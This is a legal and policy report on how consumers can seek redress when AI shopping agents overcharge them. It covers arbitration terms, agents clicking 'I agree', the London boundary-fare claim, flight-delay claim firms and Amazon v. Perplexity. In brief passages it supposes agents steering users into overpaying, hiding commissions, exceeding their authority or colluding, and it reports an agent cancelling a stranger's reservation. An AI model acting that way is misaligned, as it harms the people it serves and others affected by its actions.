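Amazon dropped arbitration in 2021, after more than 75,000 users of its Echo speakers filed demands, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. Other companies kept their arbitration clauses but rewrote them. Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Mass Arbitration Rules, Backs California Class Actions* describes terms that make claimants pay for frivolous or harassing claims. It also describes companies that refuse to pay the initial fees. Judges have become more sceptical of these tactics.

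### Ticketmaster picks a new arbitrator

Ticketmaster, which Live Nation owns, switched to New Era ADR, a new arbitration company that offered businesses protection from mass arbitration. When ticket buyers brought a class action over alleged anticompetitive practices, Ticketmaster tried to send them to New Era.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, refused to allow this in *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024). It called New Era's rules "dense, convoluted and internally contradictory", according to Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2024). Under those rules, an arbitrator would decide a few test cases and apply the results to all similar claims. The other claimants had no right to take part in the test cases, yet could lose because of them. The court also objected to limits on gathering evidence, to the way New Era chose arbitrators and to restrictions on appeals.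 For example, MSK's *Heckman v. Live Nation* reports that Ticketmaster could appeal against an order to change its conduct, but customers could not appeal against a refusal to issue one.

As a second reason, the court held that the Federal Arbitration Act didn't protect New Era's procedure because it was "not arbitration as envisioned by the FAA", a phrase Scalia had used in 2011 about class arbitration. Where the Act doesn't apply, *Concepcion* doesn't stop a court from using California's old rule against class waivers. The ticket buyers could therefore stay in court and ask for class status, as Bleemer explains in *Live Nation-Ticketmaster’s Online Mass Arbitration Program Is Tossed by the Ninth Circuit*.

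Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. Class Defense Blog's *Ninth Circuit holds that arbitration agreement adopting New Era's mass arbitration rules* (2024) calls it flawed and limited to New Era's unusual rules. The blog belongs to Mayer Brown, which represented AT&T in *Concepcion*, so it is not a neutral source. The blog is probably right that most companies' terms are safe, but any company that binds customers to the results of other people's cases should worry.

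### What users of AI agents have agreed to

The companies that offer AI agents to consumers have made quite different choices:

| Company and customers | Where a claim goes | Class actions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, outside Europe | Arbitration or small claims court | Barred |
| OpenAI, consumers in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK | The customer's local courts | Not barred |
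| Amazon, since August 2026 | Arbitration | Barred |
| Anthropic | Courts in San Francisco | Not barred |
| Google, under its general terms of 2024 | Courts in Santa Clara County, California | Not barred |

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), a user can opt out of arbitration by filling in a form within 30 days of opening an account. Users get another 30 days whenever OpenAI changes its arbitration terms, but opting out at that point restores only the previous version. Someone who first suspects steering in the third month has missed the original deadline. People who never suspect it have even less reason to look for the form.

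OpenAI has also prepared for mass arbitration. If 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration provider groups them into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees. If a full batch cost the company $1,900, the fee would be $38 per claimant, and it would take about 105,000 claimants to offset a $4 million gain, compared with 2,100 without batching. Few people would pursue $4 when they must first give OpenAI up to 60 days to settle the matter informally and attend an individual settlement conference if the company asks for one.

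Courts would probably uphold these batches, since everyone in a batch is a party to the hearing, whereas most of New Era's claimants were not. The batches are a little awkward for OpenAI, though, because its terms otherwise forbid "consolidated" claims, so customers can combine their cases only in the way that saves the company fees.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain no arbitration clause or class waiver, and some customers have brought a proposed class action against the company. They say its Claude Max plans provide far less than the advertised five or 20 times the usage of a cheaper plan, according to Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say*. Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* reports that Anthropic has asked the judge to dismiss the case. Subscribers can tell when they run out of usage, so this harm is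 much easier to notice than a bad purchase.

In other respects Anthropic's terms are hard on users. Users are responsible for every action Claude takes for them, and they agree not to rely on any action without independently confirming its accuracy. A user who checked every purchase this way would have little need for an agent. Anthropic also limits its liability to each user, as far as the law allows, to $100 or the user's last six months' payments, whichever is greater. OpenAI has a similar cap based on 12 months' payments.

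Amazon returned to arbitration five years after abandoning it. The company emailed customers about the new terms on a Friday in August, the day they took effect, according to TechSpot's *Amazon makes it harder for customers to sue* (2026). Anyone who keeps using an Amazon service accepts the terms.

### When the agent clicks "I agree"

Suppose an Amazon customer never opens the email, and a week later the customer's AI agent orders detergent from Amazon. Amazon could argue that the customer accepted arbitration by continuing to use the service. The same problem arises at any shop where an agent ticks a box to accept the terms.

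The first argument for holding customers to a shop's terms is that they authorised their AI agent to accept them. Riedl and Desai explain that human agents may do whatever they reasonably understand their task to require, even if the principal never mentioned it. Most online shops won't sell to anyone who rejects their terms, so someone who sends an agent to buy detergent has presumably authorised it to accept them. American e-commerce law also supports the shop. Almost every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two computer programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did.

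However, US courts generally enforce online terms only if the website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the customer clearly agreed. A person who sends an agent to the site never sees the page. In *Concepcion*, Scalia left states free to require companies to highlight class-action waivers, but highlighting doesn't help a person whose software reads the page for them.

This objection is weak because the law has never required people to read terms, only to have a fair chance to. A shopper who scrolls past the terms and clicks is bound by them, and it is hard to see why a shopper who sends software to click should not be. Agency law also usually treats what a human agent knows as known to the principal. If judges instead treat the software as a tool, the click is the user's own.

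*Register.com v. Verio* (2004) gives some guidance on automated access. Verio used software to query a database of domain-name owners every day. The terms appeared only after each query, so Verio argued that it had never agreed to them. A federal appeals court in New York held Verio to the terms because it knew about them and kept querying the database. This ruling would help Amazon against a customer who had read the email, but it would help much less against someone whose agent had just visited a shop for the first time.

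A state might want to require explicit permission before an agent can give up its user's right to sue. Kentucky's highest court once made a similar rule for people acting under a power of attorney, such as relatives who sign nursing home contracts. They could not agree to arbitration unless the power of attorney specifically allowed them to give up the right to go to court. The US Supreme Court struck the rule down in *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017) because it singled out arbitration. A general rule would be more likely to survive. For example, a state could say that an agent sent to buy something can't accept surprising terms that have little to do with the purchase.

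American courts will probably hold users to a shop's ordinary terms when their agents buy from it. The shop's case is weaker if its terms never appeared in anything the agent received, or if the user had asked the agent only to compare prices. An agent's mistake about its authority is harder to put right when the agent is software. In Riedl and Desai's example, a human agent who spends $150 on a delivery when the limit was $100 must pay the extra $50. An AI agent has no money of its own, so the user, the shop or the agent's provider has to bear the loss.

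Agents could help people avoid these terms. They can read every contract that their principals would skip, choose a shop without a class waiver when the price is the same, and send in opt-out forms before the deadline. A user would be wise to have a different company's agent check the terms that come with the first agent. But if millions of people opted out this way, companies would have good reason to withdraw the option.

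### Why the click matters less in Europe

European law also starts from authority. Rida (2025) writes in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* that an agent's acceptance binds its user only within the powers the user gave it, unless the shop had good reason to think the agent had more. The shop must also provide information before the sale and a chance to correct mistakes. Rida, a trainee lawyer in Paris, expects the EU's new digital identity wallet to help. It could carry a certificate that an agent may spend up to €100 for a named person, which the shop could check before accepting the order. A spending limit wouldn't settle whether the agent may accept an arbitration clause, but the user could limit that as well.

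A user's consent often doesn't decide whether an arbitration clause is enforceable. Under the EU's directive on unfair contract terms, a court may refuse to enforce a clause that forces consumers into private arbitration, even if the consumer personally clicked to accept it. In the UK, such a clause does not bind a consumer whose claim is for £5,000 or less.

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* accordingly let consumers sue at home under their own country's law. They also direct people in the EEA to a European Commission dispute-resolution website, which closed in July 2025. Business users in Europe must go to court in San Francisco. EU countries must also let approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of groups, so a consumer in Lyon whose agent overpaid by €4 could benefit from a case that one of these organisations brings.

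## The London rail fares claim: compensation that few people collected

Britain also lets one person sue on behalf of a whole group of consumers, but so far only over breaches of competition law. Since October 2015 a specialist court, the Competition Appeal Tribunal, has been able to hear opt-out claims, which include everyone affected unless they ask to leave. Justin Gutmann brought several against train companies, arguing that they had let London passengers pay twice for part of a journey. One company settled in 2024 and offered up to £25 million, but passengers collected less than £217,000.

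### A ticket from the edge of the zone

A Travelcard gives unlimited travel within certain London fare zones, so a holder who takes a train out of London has already paid for the first part of the trip. For the rest, they need only a boundary fare, a ticket that starts at the edge of the outermost zone on their Travelcard.

Suppose a passenger with a Travelcard for zones 1 to 6 travels from Waterloo to Southampton, and the ordinary ticket costs £50 while the boundary fare is £44. Buying the ordinary ticket wastes £6, but nothing about the journey reveals this. The passenger pays the advertised price, the ticket opens the barriers and the train goes to Southampton.

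The cheaper ticket wasn't easy to find, according to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's trial judgment, *Justin Gutmann v First MTR South Western Trains Limited* (2025). Ticket offices sold boundary fares, but staff in London didn't routinely ask customers whether they had a Travelcard. None of the companies sold the fares online, and Trainline, the largest independent seller, didn't offer them on its public website.

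A passenger could usually save the same amount by buying an ordinary ticket from the last station inside their zones. But they had to work out which station that was and know that the ticket was valid even if their train didn't stop there. At the trial, a manager who had spent his whole career in the rail industry tried to identify the station for a trip to Cambridge and first picked the wrong one.

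None of the companies tracked sales of boundary fares, and South Western Railway's commercial director learned of the fares only because of the lawsuit.

### £25 million offered, £217,000 claimed

Stagecoach ran the South Western trains until August 2017. It denied wrongdoing but settled for up to about half of the £49.5 million, including interest, that Gutmann's economist thought the claim was worth. The economist's figures implied about 1.4 million eligible passengers, and Gutmann's side hoped that 10% to 20% of them would claim. The tribunal doubted that even 10% would.

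Passengers had six months to claim. According to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Justin Gutmann v First MTR South Western Trains Limited and Another* (2025), the administrator received 15,274 claims and rejected more than half, including duplicates, fraudulent claims and claims without enough evidence. The take-up rate was about 0.5%, and the 7,290 valid claims came to £216,725, or about £30 each.

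Stagecoach paid £15.7 million in all under the settlement:

| Who received it | Amount |
|---|---|
| Passengers | £0.22 million |
| The Access to Justice Foundation, a charity | £3.78 million |
| Solicitors and barristers | £4.48 million |
| Woodsford, the litigation funder | £6.04 million |
| Insurers | £0.43 million |
| Publicity and handling of claims | £0.75 million |

It kept the other £14.8 million that it had offered to passengers.

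A litigation funder pays the costs of a case in return for a profit if the case succeeds. The insurers covered the risk that Gutmann would have to pay the train companies' costs, because the loser in an English court usually pays the winner's costs. On the tribunal's figures, Woodsford got back 2.3 times what the Stagecoach claim had cost it, though it probably did much worse overall because the other claims failed. Woodsford thought its contract entitled it to a further £24.3 million, more than 100 times what all the passengers received.

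Gutmann gave several explanations for the low take-up. This was the first settlement of its kind to reach the payment stage, and people who have heard many warnings about scams may not want to give their bank details to an unfamiliar website. The journeys were also years old, so many passengers would have struggled to remember them.

Another reason is that people who had never heard of boundary fares would not remember being overcharged. About 96% of the claims used the option that required the least evidence, so few passengers seem to have had good records.

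### The other companies win

Gutmann went to trial against the remaining companies in June 2024 and lost in October 2025. The tribunal assumed that each company dominated its market, but found that none had abused its position. It held that competition law doesn't require a dominant company to help every customer pay the lowest price, or to advertise a ticket that would save some of them money.

A Travelcard holder who bought a full ticket paid twice for the same travel, but the train company was paid only once, because it received a share of Travelcard revenue only when passengers used the cards on its trains. One company had kept boundary fares off its ticket machines because of concerns about fraud, which the tribunal accepted as a good reason.

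Gutmann also failed to prove that passengers didn't know about the fares. His side had a pilot survey of 73 Travelcard holders, but nobody could tell whether they answered the key question before or after the interviewer explained what a boundary fare was. Felstiner and colleagues had pointed out the same problem with asking workers about their symptoms. Ticket sales didn't prove it either, because no one knew how often Travelcard holders left London by train. Even informed passengers don't always buy the cheapest ticket. One witness had given a walking group instructions for buying boundary fares, and most of the members who could have used one bought something else.

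Gutmann will not appeal, according to *Pushing the boundaries* by Linklaters, which represented the transport secretary in the case. Cleary Gottlieb's *CAT Rejects Consumer Class Action Against Train Operators* (2025) describes the ruling as the tribunal's second judgment on the merits of an opt-out claim in ten years, and the second defeat for consumers. Consumers first won six days later, against Apple over its App Store charges.

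### Take-up in other settlements

A take-up rate of 0.5% is very low, but low rates are common. In *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), FTC staff studied 149 US consumer settlements handled by seven claims administrators. Where people had to file a claim, the median rate was 9%. The average weighted by the number of people notified was 4%, which means that large settlements tended to have lower rates.

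The design of the notice seemed to matter. Emails produced fewer claims than letters and postcards, and posted notices produced more claims if they came with a claim form. Claim rates were also higher when the notice mentioned payment prominently and in plain English. These are comparisons between different settlements, not experiments, so differences between the cases may explain some of the gap.

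The FTC staff calculated their rates from the number of people who were sent a notice. Gutmann's side relied partly on posters in the London Underground, which many eligible passengers may never have seen or connected with their own journeys. The FCA expects a far higher rate, 75%, for car loans, where lenders have to contact borrowers and the payments are much larger.

The tribunal now wants lawyers to consider how many people will claim before it approves a settlement. In a later case over car delivery charges, payments will start at £25 to attract more claims, and the class could receive up to £56 million of the £93 million total, according to Rose (2026), in *CAT bets on £25 payout appealing to car delivery class members*. The £25 minimum alone may not attract many more claims, since few rail passengers claimed about £30, but people are more likely to remember buying a car than a train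 ticket.

Companies can avoid the problem by paying people without asking them to claim. Apple paid $400 million in 2016 after losing a price-fixing case over e-books, and Amazon and other booksellers credited most customers' accounts automatically because they already knew who had bought which books. When Amazon settled an FTC case in 2025 about sign-ups to its Prime subscription, it again used its own records, automatically refunding up to $51 to people who had joined through the disputed pages and had hardly used the service. Others had to file a claim.

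### Who should get the leftover money

A collective claim can compensate victims and make a wrongdoer pay for the harm it caused. When few victims collect their money, the claim fails to compensate most of them, but it may still make the wrongdoer pay, depending on what happens to the unclaimed money.

Suppose a company's agent steers a million principals into overpaying by $4 each. The company agrees to make $4 million available, and 1% of the principals claim. Leaving legal costs aside, these are the main options:

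| Who gets the leftover money | The company pays | Each claimant gets |
|---|---|---|
| The company | $40,000 | $4 |
| A charity | $4 million | $4 |
| Lawyers and funders | $4 million | $4 |
| The people who claimed | $4 million | $400 |

If the unclaimed money goes back to the company, the company keeps 99% of what it took. Sharing the money among claimants makes the company pay in full, but paying someone $400 for a $4 loss would attract false claims. Giving it to a charity seems best when the victims can't be reached, although the charity's work may not help them. New Law Journal's *CAT pays dividends for Access to Justice Foundation* (2026) reports that the foundation is using the rail money for grants to free legal advice services.

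After a trial, unclaimed damages go to that charity under British law, except for any part the tribunal uses to pay the claimants' costs. Parties who settle can agree on a different arrangement. Under the Stagecoach settlement, Gutmann could ask for the first £10.2 million, less whatever passengers claimed, to go towards legal costs and fees. Stagecoach kept anything above that.

Stagecoach could therefore expect to pay about £15.7 million whether passengers claimed nothing or £10.2 million. The low take-up hardly affected what it paid, but left far more for the lawyers and funder. The tribunal heard from Fair Civil Justice, a campaign group that opposes collective actions, because of the danger that the lawyers and funder would receive rewards "inversely proportional to the take up they achieve in practice" (Legal Futures' *Lobby group to intervene on distribution of £10m in unclaimed damages*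 quotes the ruling).

That danger exists even if nobody acts on it. In this case the tribunal found that no one had behaved improperly, and Gutmann's team had rebuilt the claims website and dropped a request for proof of address. The lawyers, funder and insurers also agreed to the charity payment, which the settlement didn't require, but they disagreed about how to divide the remaining £6.2 million. Woodsford and the insurers wanted £5.7 million of it, while Gutmann's solicitors argued that Woodsford had already received enough. Woodsford and the insurers also wanted Stagecoach to fund half of the charity payment. The tribunal refused because that would have changed the settlement after it was agreed.

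Lawyers would have a better incentive if their pay depended on how much people collect. US law already requires this for settlements paid in coupons, where any fee based on the coupons' value must depend on how many are redeemed.

It is also unclear whether Stagecoach did anything wrong. Its conduct never went to trial, but the tribunal cleared the company that took over its trains of much the same accusations. Stagecoach may therefore have paid £15.7 million over lawful conduct, and almost none of that money reached passengers.

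### Britain reviews its opt-out claims

By the end of 2025, opt-out and other collective claims before the tribunal had more than 750 million members in total, according to Legal Futures' *UK class actions have three-quarters of a billion members* (2026). That is about 11 memberships for every UK resident, so a typical person belongs to many claims and has probably heard of few of them.

The government asked for evidence on the system in August 2025 and published proposals on 17 July 2026. It wants to make it harder for opt-out claims to get the tribunal's permission to proceed, according to Clifford Chance's *The UK government's proposed competition law reforms* (2026). It is also considering whether leftover money should go to the Access to Justice Foundation, the consumer group Which?, or both.

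Another proposal would lift the British ban on damages-based agreements for opt-out claims. Under these agreements, lawyers or funders take a percentage of the proceeds. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that in its 2023 *PACCAR* ruling, the Supreme Court held that many funders' contracts counted as such agreements, which made them unenforceable. Lifting the ban would make cases easier to fund, but it would improve take-up only if the percentage applied to the money people collect, not the money on offer.

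Funding is a serious obstacle to claims over small losses. Legal Futures' *Government set to allow DBAs in opt-out collective actions* reports that claimants' budgets often reach £20 million or more. Respondents told the government that a claim now has to be worth at least £500 million to attract a funder, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Swifter, simpler, stricter*. At £4 each, that would take 125 million victims, almost twice the population of the UK. Large cases are attractive because costs don't rise in proportion to the sum at stake. Rose's *Lawyers to be paid £12m out of £260m Google claim settlement* (2026) reports that the lawyers will receive £12 million of a £260 million settlement with Google, less than 5%.

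The consultation closed on 25 September. Earlier that month, a minister still had no date for legislation on litigation funding (Rose, 2026, *Still no timescale on litigation funding reform, minister admits*). According to The Global Legal Post's *A new direction for UK collective actions?*, the review is unlikely to be a priority for the new prime minister, Andy Burnham.

A separate Law Commission project may matter more to people who use AI agents. A British shopper whose agent hid a commission would usually have a complaint under consumer law, which opt-out claims don't cover. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is considering whether they should, according to Mondaq's *Law Commission to consider introduction of opt-out consumer class actions regime*. For now, such a shopper would depend mainly on the CMA, which can order refunds itself and has ordered £2.3 million of redress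 since April, according to *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026).

### Could agents' records replace the claim form?

Passengers did not need compensation for journeys beyond their zones if they used an Oyster card, London's travel smartcard, with their Travelcard loaded on it. The system charged them only for the extra distance because the Travelcard and the journey were on the same record.

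Passengers with separate tickets had to fill in a form because no company could easily see that they had bought both a Travelcard and a Southampton ticket. An AI agent that had bought both would have records of the purchases, from which software could work out the £6. With the passenger's permission, the agent's provider could send the claims administrator the two ticket numbers and a payment address. The administrator would check the numbers with the sellers, which should stop most invented claims, and then send the money.

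Some payments would go to people who weren't overcharged. A passenger who left their Travelcard at home had to buy the full ticket, but the agent's records would look the same as for someone who was overcharged. Paying a few such people by mistake seems better than using a form that leaves more than 99% of those eligible unpaid.

Finding old records is a bigger difficulty. Gutmann's claims against Stagecoach went back to 2015, and many people will change agents, email addresses and bank cards over ten years. Courts could order automatic refunds much more often if the law required providers to keep purchase records for as long as users can sue, and to give users a copy when they leave.

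Records like these might also have helped Gutmann at trial by showing how often Travelcard holders bought full tickets. They wouldn't have changed the ruling that the companies had no duty to point out the cheaper ticket. A passenger's own agent could have that duty and could buy the right ticket in the first place. If a claim form were still needed, the agent could fill it in, as software already does in compensation claims for delayed flights.

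## Flight-delay claim firms: software that finds and pursues claims

A claim firm such as AirHelp asks a passenger for a flight number, works out within seconds whether the airline probably owes money, and pursues the claim in return for a share of the compensation. Of all widely used services, this is the closest to a monitoring agent that also files claims. But it depends on an unusual law that gives passengers a fixed sum for a late flight.

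### What a late flight is worth

EU Regulation 261/2004 covers flights leaving the EU, and flights into the EU on EU airlines. A passenger who reaches their destination more than three hours late can claim:

| Journey | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,500 km | €250 |
| Over 1,500 km within the EU, or 1,500 to 3,500 km elsewhere | €400 |
| Anything longer | €600, or €300 if the delay is four hours or less |

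The price of the ticket makes no difference, so someone who paid €20 for a short flight can claim €250. Passengers don't have to show that the delay caused them any loss. The airline owes nothing if it proves that extraordinary circumstances, such as a storm, caused the delay and that no reasonable measures would have avoided it.

A typical claim goes like this:

1. The passenger enters the flight number and date. AirHelp has also offered to search customers' email for old bookings.
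2. Software looks up the distance and the arrival time. It may also check the weather and whether other planes were leaving the same airport, to judge whether the airline has an excuse.
3. The passenger authorises the firm to act, or transfers the claim to it.
4. The firm writes to the airline, and may sue if the airline refuses.
5. The airline pays, and the firm deducts its fee.

AirHelp has typically charged 35% of the compensation, and another 15% if it has to take legal action. Suppose a flight from Paris to Athens, about 2,100 km, arrives four hours late. If the airline pays the €400 compensation when asked, the firm keeps €140 and the passenger gets €260. If the firm has to sue and wins, each gets €200. If the claim fails, the passenger pays nothing.

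A passenger who wrote to the airline could have kept the whole €400, but many people would give up after one refusal. A passenger with a 50% chance of succeeding alone would get €200 on average. With a firm that wins 80% of its cases, that passenger would get an average of €208 after fees without legal action, or €160 with it. People who would never have written to the airline would gain on average in both cases.

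Before claim firms became common, few passengers seem to have received what airlines owed them. In an old Danish survey, only 2% to 4% of those entitled to compensation received it, according to EUbusiness. In a German one, more than 20% of passengers who complained never got a reply. If 3% of entitled passengers collect €400 each, a delay costs the airline an average of €12 per entitled passenger. Good recent figures are scarce, so it is hard to say how much claim firms have raised the share of passengers who get paid.

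These passengers had all noticed the delay, but many did not know that it entitled them to money or lacked the patience to insist on payment. Claim firms are therefore good evidence that software can pursue claims, but much weaker evidence that it can discover harms nobody has noticed.

### The airlines respond

In 2016 Ryanair began dealing directly with clients of Bott & Co, an English law firm that handled flight claims through a largely automated website. Ryanair paid the compensation straight to the passengers, so Bott had to chase its own clients for its fee. In *Bott & Co v Ryanair* (2022), the UK Supreme Court ruled 3–2 that the firm had a right to take its fee from the compensation. Ryanair has also told passengers in its terms to claim from the airline first and give it 28 days to answer before involving anyone else.

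Air Europa's contract forbade passengers to transfer their claims. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that airlines can't impose such a ban. Without this protection, an airline could shut out firms that buy claims by adding a contract term that few passengers would read.

Airlines rightly point out that passengers keep all the money when the airline pays them directly. If airlines promptly paid everyone who asked, claim firms would have little work.

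The EU has revised the regulation for the first time in 22 years. Most of the new rules will apply from 23 October 2027, according to the claim firm SkyRefund's guide *What the EU's 2026 Passenger Rights Reform Means for You* (2026). The main novelty, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes landmark agreement on revised air passenger rights* (2026), is that airlines must tell passengers about their right to compensation and how to request it within 96 hours of the end of the journey.

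The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives passengers nine months to request compensation. The airline then has 30 days to pay or explain why it won't. If someone else files the request, the airline may ask for proof that the passenger authorised it.

The notice should help people who don't know their rights, and it costs them nothing. But the nine-month limit will hurt services that search old email for flights people have forgotten. Until now national law has set the time limit, which is about three years in Germany. BEUC's *EU lawmakers agree to improve air passenger rights* (2026), a statement by the European consumer organisation, welcomes a clearer list of extraordinary circumstances, which should stop airlines from refusing claims on unjustified grounds. *Inside the EU's bittersweet deal to update air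 passenger rights* (Leal, 2026) reports that other consumer groups think the reform falls short, while airline associations see no winners.

Passengers will still have to ask for delay compensation, even though the same regulation makes airlines automatically refund part of the fare within 14 days to anyone they move to a lower class. An airline knows who was on a late flight and when it arrived, so it could pay everyone automatically unless it had an excuse for the delay. That would cost airlines much more than paying only those who ask. The regulation requires the Commission to report within five years on whether to automate claims or payments further.

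### Why the same software would struggle with AI agents

Claim firms can automate their work because the data are public, the test is simple and the sum is fixed. None of this is true of most losses caused by AI agents:

| What a claim needs | Late flight | Agent that overpays by $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Airports and tracking sites publish arrival times | The provider holds the rejected offers and the commissions |
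| Test | Was the passenger more than three hours late? | Was there a better offer, given what this person wanted? |
| Sum | €250, €400 or €600 | The difference from a price that someone has to establish |

One flight lookup can answer the main question for all 180 people on a plane. Shoppers may each have bought something different for different reasons, so software has to start again for each of them.

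Judges had to clarify even the flight-delay test. In 2014 the Court of Justice considered a Germanwings flight that touched down 2 hours and 58 minutes late and reached its parking position five minutes later. It held that a flight arrives when the first door opens, which put this one over the three-hour limit. Every claim firm could then apply that definition to every flight. But a ruling on whether one shopper would have accepted slower delivery to save $4 would settle almost nothing about other shoppers.

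The size of the claim also matters. A firm that takes a 35% share earns €87.50 on a €250 claim, which can pay for some human work, but only $1.40 on a $4 claim.

Legislators could set fixed compensation for some losses involving AI agents, as they have for late flights. For example, a law could entitle a shopper to $50 whenever an agent's provider took a commission on a purchase without disclosing it. Nobody would have to work out what the shopper would otherwise have paid, but the commission would have to appear in a record that the shopper's software could read, as a flight's arrival time does now.

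As with multiplied damages, the right sum depends on how many people claim it. If a provider takes $4 from each of a million users, and 8% of them claim $50, it pays back the $4 million it took. If monitoring agents raise the claim rate to 80%, it pays ten times as much.

### Software that shops don't want

A monitoring agent that checks purchases has to see shops' prices, but shops may deny it access. Van Loo argues in *Consumer Agents* that businesses have long used lawsuits and technical barriers against software that helps their customers. One example is Block Party, an app by the engineer Tracy Chou that let Twitter users press one button to block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive tweet. Twitter ended the app's free access, and the business failed.

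Van Loo traces the problem to the 1930s, when Congress strengthened those who help workers and investors, such as unions and stockbrokers. Consumer law concentrated on policing sellers and left out those who might help buyers. This can cost buyers considerable sums. In studies Van Loo cites, mobile phone customers overpaid by 8% on average because they chose the wrong plan among those offered by a single company. People on Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, paid roughly 30% more for prescriptions for the same reason.

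Van Loo wants lawmakers to impose stricter duties on such helpers and also to remove the barriers they face. California has taken a step toward removing those barriers by letting people obtain their data from businesses in a form that software can read. A monitoring agent could use this right to collect a person's purchase history, even from a shop that blocks the agent from browsing its site. The history would include the prices the person paid, but not necessarily the cheaper offers available at the time.

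Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) make the more ambitious argument, in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, that people's agents could identify common grievances and coordinate complaints, or leave a service together. Suppose 3,000 agents each find an unexplained $3 fee on their principal's bill. No single customer would complain about it, but together the agents could send a regulator 3,000 matching receipts. Pooled price checks could reveal the harm, and coordination would add a way to act on it.

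Pattison and colleagues offer this as a possibility, and admit that systems of many agents could also collude or fail in a cascade. Agents that can organise 3,000 justified complaints can also organise as many unjustified ones, for example to frighten a small restaurant into giving refunds. A regulator should therefore ask for the receipts and not just count complaints.

They propose that people who may use a service should normally be able to send an agent in their place. The agent should identify itself, and the platform should say how it treats agents and restrict them only to prevent concrete harms, by the mildest means that work. (Boulos works for an AI company, Imbue, which might benefit from such rules.)

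Platforms have good reasons to exclude some agents. Bird's agent entered the fitness booking system on behalf of a real customer and cancelled a stranger's reservation. But that supports restricting what agents can do rather than excluding them. The booking system should have stopped anyone, human or software, from cancelling someone else's reservation.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important court case on shutting out agents involves Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet includes an AI assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), when a user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which analyse them and send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon.

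Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told it that its AI products were not welcome. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Comet assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. Perplexity responded that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

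Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues, on 9 March 2026. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company was liable for continuing to use Facebook on its users' behalf after Facebook told it to stop. On that view, a customer's permission isn't enough if the platform objects. The injunction never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

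The Ninth Circuit overturned it on 4 August. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that "whoever" means a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes a passage describing the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Since Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, the user was the person who accessed Amazon.

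The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users of AI browsers criminals. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest challenge on 10 September and that the ruling still stands.

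For someone who wants to build a monitoring agent, the position under the CFAA in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers is roughly this:

| How the agent works | Risk under the CFAA |
|---|---|
| It reads pages that its user has already opened | Low |
| It operates its user's browser, as Comet does | Probably low |
| It contacts the shop from its provider's servers | Unclear |

The first row reflects an earlier case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension passively collected data that Meta had already sent to users' computers. A passive monitor like this could record the prices its user sees, but couldn't look for better ones. A monitor that checks thousands of prices a day would be much easier to run from its provider's servers, and the Ninth Circuit didn't decide whether running it there is legal.

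According to ZwillGen, the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that the CFAA requires. It expressly declined to say whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, such as under tort law. The answer might also change if agents act with less direction from their users. The case isn't over, because the appeal concerned only the preliminary injunction.

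Contracts are probably the greatest threat to monitoring agents. In a footnote, the court said its ruling doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. The data company hiQ won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn, but a judge later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

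If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, the user may also be the one who breaks its rules. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users. That would seem an odd way to treat customers, and Amazon could more easily close their accounts. The threat of losing an account might stop people from using a monitoring agent that occasionally saves them $4.

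The ruling neither requires Amazon to help agents nor prevents it from blocking them by technical means. The interoperability duty in Warner's draft bill would go further by making large platforms admit registered agents.

### Who pays the monitor, and who checks it

A claim firm that takes a percentage of the compensation has an interest in winning, but not in pursuing every worthwhile claim. Suppose a €400 claim has a 50% chance of succeeding in court and would cost €150 to pursue, which nobody will reimburse. The claim is worth bringing because its average return of €200 exceeds the cost. But a firm that keeps half the compensation can expect only €100, so it will drop the case. Customers may take a refusal to mean that they have no claim.

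A free monitor could have a worse conflict of interest, because someone other than the customer has to pay for it. Honey looked for savings as its users shopped, while it earned commissions from the stores. A subscription avoids that problem, but at $3 a month, or $36 a year, a monitor would have to recover nine $4 losses each year to cover its cost.

Another problem arises if the monitor uses the same AI model as the agent it watches, because the two may overlook the same things. Suppose the agent overlooks 10% of better offers. A monitor that also overlooks 10%, but independently of the agent, would leave 1% undiscovered. If the monitor instead overlooks 70% of the offers the agent overlooked, 7% remain undiscovered.

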